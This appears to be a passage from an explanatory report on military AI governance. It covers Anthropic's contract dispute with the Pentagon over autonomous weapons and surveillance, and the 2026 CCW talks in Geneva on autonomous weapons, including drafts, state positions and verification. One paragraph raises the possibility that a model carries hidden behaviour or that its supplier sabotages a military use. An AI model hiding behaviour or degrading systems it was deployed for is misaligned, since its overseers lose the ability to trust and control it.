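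On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, whatever happens to the broader measures that Lin found unlawful.

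### Who should set the limits

A company that has trained and tested a model may know weaknesses that its customers don't. Amodei told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The engineers in the bulldozer example also knew about their weapon's flaw, but they considered its use the captain's responsibility. If they had refused to sell it for use near civilians, the driver might have lived. A model can perform badly even when its use is lawful in principle.

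This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic's technical objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if tests showed that a later model was reliable enough to select targets. Its objection to mass surveillance is partly technical too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But that objection also depends on a view of what the law should forbid, which the legislature normally decides in a democracy.

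The government argues that military rules should be set by people whom voters can remove, and Amodei is not one of them. Private rules could also be impractical in combat. Officers on a warship that used Claude to sort radar tracks for its missile defences might have 50 seconds to act, too little time to work out whether that use counted as "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael said in a court declaration that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If each supplier had its own list of banned uses, a weapon built with software from five companies would have to comply with all five lists. Another company might refuse to let its software help defend a particular ally, and people who approve of Anthropic's conditions might not approve of that.

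These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do, but they don't alone justify treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur. The best argument for doing so is that no test can rule out hidden behaviour in a model, and a supplier with moral objections to a use has a motive to interfere with it. However, a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet, so Anthropic's open refusal is weak evidence of such a plan.

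The June memorandum addresses the same fear through contracts, which must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. That term differs from Anthropic's terms mainly on the two disputed uses.

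| | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Banned | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Allowed if lawful |
| How the limits can change | Both sides renegotiate the contract | The law changes |

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its own. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which The Information published. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business. If the layer is software that blocks some requests, it could restrain the military more than a contractual ban that Anthropic had no way to enforce. Its value would depend on which requests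 it blocked and whether the Pentagon could have it removed. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

For autonomous weapons, an "any lawful use" clause adds little protection beyond the law of war. The requirements for senior review and testing come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy. A company that accepts the clause therefore relies largely on the Pentagon's rules to keep its model out of an unreliable weapon. A little over three months after OpenAI announced its deal, the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite those rules.

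## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the armies of every country that joined it, and it would be much harder to change than the Pentagon's rules, which a president can order rewritten in 90 days. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia and the United States opposed this, and the conference agreed on a vaguer plan.

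### One objection is enough

The CCW regulates particular weapons through five protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two and can decline the rest. Supporters of a treaty want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single party objects. Any party can therefore block a new protocol, even though the protocol would bind only the states that chose to accept it. Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out, but it also had the power to stop them from making one through the CCW.

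Many states accept decision by consensus because it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Japan, India and South Korea all gave that as a reason to stay with the CCW at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Consensus has also worked before, as when the parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly unfair because the parties agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but they have not banned a weapon since the mid-1990s.

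### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, and they met once a year from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The group's instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said this mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), deliberately leaving open whether that instrument would be a treaty, a voluntary declaration or something in between.

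The experts then had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented on it. The parties gave the subject even less time. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most proposals take a two-tier approach. They prohibit some autonomous weapons completely and allow the others under restrictions, for example on what they may attack and for how long. Governments disagree mostly about which weapons to prohibit. Those most cautious about prohibitions would ban only what the law of war already forbids, so the first tier would add little to existing law.

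In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of them.

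For the weapons that remain legal, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. Under these two rules, the commander could set the roadside gun to fire at tanks, but not at people or at every vehicle moving towards the platoon. Earlier drafts included the restriction on targets, but the chair's draft of July 2026 did not.

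The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, defines autonomous weapons by their ability to choose and attack a target without human intervention, much as the Pentagon and the ICRC do. It also requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

"Context-appropriate" is the most important word in that phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of one consultation asked whether somebody must always have direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether control could sometimes come earlier. If earlier control is enough, the phrase is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would not guarantee that a person approves each strike.

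### What the experts cut

The July 2026 draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects their users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, so that people could work out afterwards what had happened and why.

The experts adopted their final report in the early hours of 5 September without those four requirements. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version also has no references to design and development or to ethics, and it covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. When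 delegates quoted the report the following week, the phrase about people had changed to "control and human judgment".

In den Bosch still called the report "a monumental result". He had a point about its description of autonomous weapons, which the group had been unable to agree on for a decade. In a UN-transcribed meeting shortly before the report's adoption, he put on record how the group understood that description. Whether a system counts depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose. A drone like the Altius, which can reportedly choose its own targets but may not be allowed to, would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon in every mode.

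He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the people planning an attack have identified and a category within which the weapon picks its own targets. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction, and neither explanation settles the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

The agreed text is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

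### What governments say they want

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It also said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" that could reduce harm, much as Arkin has argued. These quotations come from the UN's automatic transcript of an interpreter's English.

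The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when armies should review a weapon they have modified. Its delegate wanted a mandate of several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups. These are real problems, but the request would be more persuasive if the United States had not just helped to remove widely supported provisions from the text. In November it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news site Jurist.

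Israel said little about the content of any rules. It called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and stressed that the report did not prejudge what would follow. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), the Guardian listed Israel, Russia and the United States among the states resisting a timetable for a binding agreement.

India also wanted to keep deliberating. It warned against the "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and said that states "inhabit different security realities", implying that a country with hostile neighbours may need these weapons. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, has called for a ban since 2013. It told the November conference that the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

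China's position is the least clear. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce a mandate everyone could accept, but neither statement commits China to any prohibition.

Most of the other speakers wanted to move from discussion to negotiation. Austria said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" and wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It feared that without one, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Ireland said that further conceptual discussions were "no longer appropriate". The ICRC's representative told delegates that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The ICRC thought governments could settle the remaining disputes during negotiations, including the one over its proposed ban on weapons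 that target people.

The number of states on this side depends on who is counting and what they count. Human Rights Watch put it at 76 in September, including 70 parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of the membership. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some of the apparent growth may come from a looser definition than the title suggests. Both counts are majorities, but a larger majority has no more power under the consensus rule.

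### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. But by midweek a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold plainly wants a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but he quotes the wording at each stage.

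| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
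| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made most of the concessions, trying to win over both Russia and the United States. The last concessions were for Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no authority to agree to negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. The Group of Governmental Experts is to do the work in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether the result should be binding.

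The removal of the word "negotiate" may be the least important change to the CCW mandate, though it got the most attention. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. That mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the CCW mandate no longer names a protocol. The experts could therefore fulfil it by spending two years writing a list of good practices.

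The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" summed up the two-tier approach, and the mandate no longer provides for either tier. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that the work would establish which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate. Supporters of the two-tier approach can quote him at the next meeting, but his remark does not oblige Russia to accept a prohibition.

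Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is at least a small one, because the group has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, but at this pace the technology will change much faster than the mandate. The experts received their previous instructions in November 2023, before the V2U or the drones over Zaporizhzhia appeared.

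### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now go elsewhere. Panama suggested an option that remains partly inside the convention. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the original convention, so a state might still be able to veto it then.

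The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting treaty. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* describes a report in which the UN Secretary-General encouraged the Assembly to take up the issue alongside the existing talks, because it is the most inclusive UN body. The arms trade treaty is a good precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. China, which had abstained, joined seven years later.

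Willing governments could also negotiate on their own, as they did over anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada invited the states that wanted a ban to write one themselves, and they had a treaty by the end of 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined.

Singapore's delegate raised the main objection to both routes, that a binding treaty could "hardly be considered effective" if states with "significant capabilities" in autonomous weapons stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the mine treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came out of the General Assembly.

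The mine treaty still had some effect on countries outside it. Trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for three decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But mines were old, cheap weapons that many generals thought they could do without. Armies are only starting to find out what autonomous drones can do, and Ukraine would be very unlikely to give them up while Russia kept them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave even the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

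A separate treaty would probably do the most good if it included the countries that export drones and components. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, the drone at the centre of the Libyan case, and told the experts that their work should not be the basis for a binding agreement. A treaty without Turkey would leave buyers with a willing supplier. A ban limited to weapons that target people might attract more governments, because they could still use autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks.

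Moving the talks out of the CCW could also split the majority. South Africa wants binding rules but warned against such a move. India objected to a "parallel set of rules", and Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive". Supporters could put off the choice by preparing a treaty elsewhere while the experts meet in Geneva. That might also lead Russia and the United States to offer more in Geneva, since they would have little reason to compromise if they believed the majority would never leave.

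### Checking a software setting

Whichever route they take, governments will need a way to check who is obeying the rules. The CCW has no inspectors, and Turkey insisted that the experts' report should not require anyone to share "source code or training data sets". Other governments are unlikely to be more willing to share these. Ukraine already encrypts its drone software, and publishing how a drone recognises a tank would help the enemy disguise its tanks.

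Inspections would have limited value even if governments allowed them, because an army could remove banned software the day before an inspection and reinstall it the day after. Random sampling would work well for a banned type of shell. It would also work for software if the software stayed in place. If an army had loaded it onto one in a hundred of its 100,000 drones, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

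The experts' "is capable of" wording bases the rule on what a weapon can do, which is easier to check than how soldiers use it because inspectors do not have to find out which mode was on. But the wording could cover a great many weapons. A drone that marks possible targets for its pilot and flies itself into the one the pilot picks may need only a small change to pick targets itself. Few armies fighting a war would accept a rule that covered every drone a programmer could convert in an afternoon. If the rule covered only drones with the change already installed, inspectors would again have to look for a file.

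The best evidence may come after a strike, from computers like those that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators could test whether such a computer selects pictures of soldiers, which would be a fairly good check on compliance with the ICRC's proposed ban on target profiles representing people. The test would not help them verify "control and human judgment", because they cannot learn from the wreckage what a commander knew or considered before the launch. The enemy will often recover the drone and has a motive to tamper with the evidence, so more than one laboratory would need to examine it.

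Armies could also record human decisions. Each time an operator approved a target, the control station could save the picture, the time and the operator's identity in a form that would reveal any later changes. The records would survive the drone's destruction, and a government accused of an unlawful strike could show investigators the relevant one without publishing its software. The government might refuse, and a record of approval would not prove that the operator had thought about the target for longer than the Israeli officer's 20 seconds. But a government that said a person had approved a strike would be much harder to believe if it could not produce a record of the approval.

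The United States has proposed a milder measure: states would voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. This would take little effort and might reveal useful differences between armies, but it would rely on governments to describe their own conduct accurately. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.
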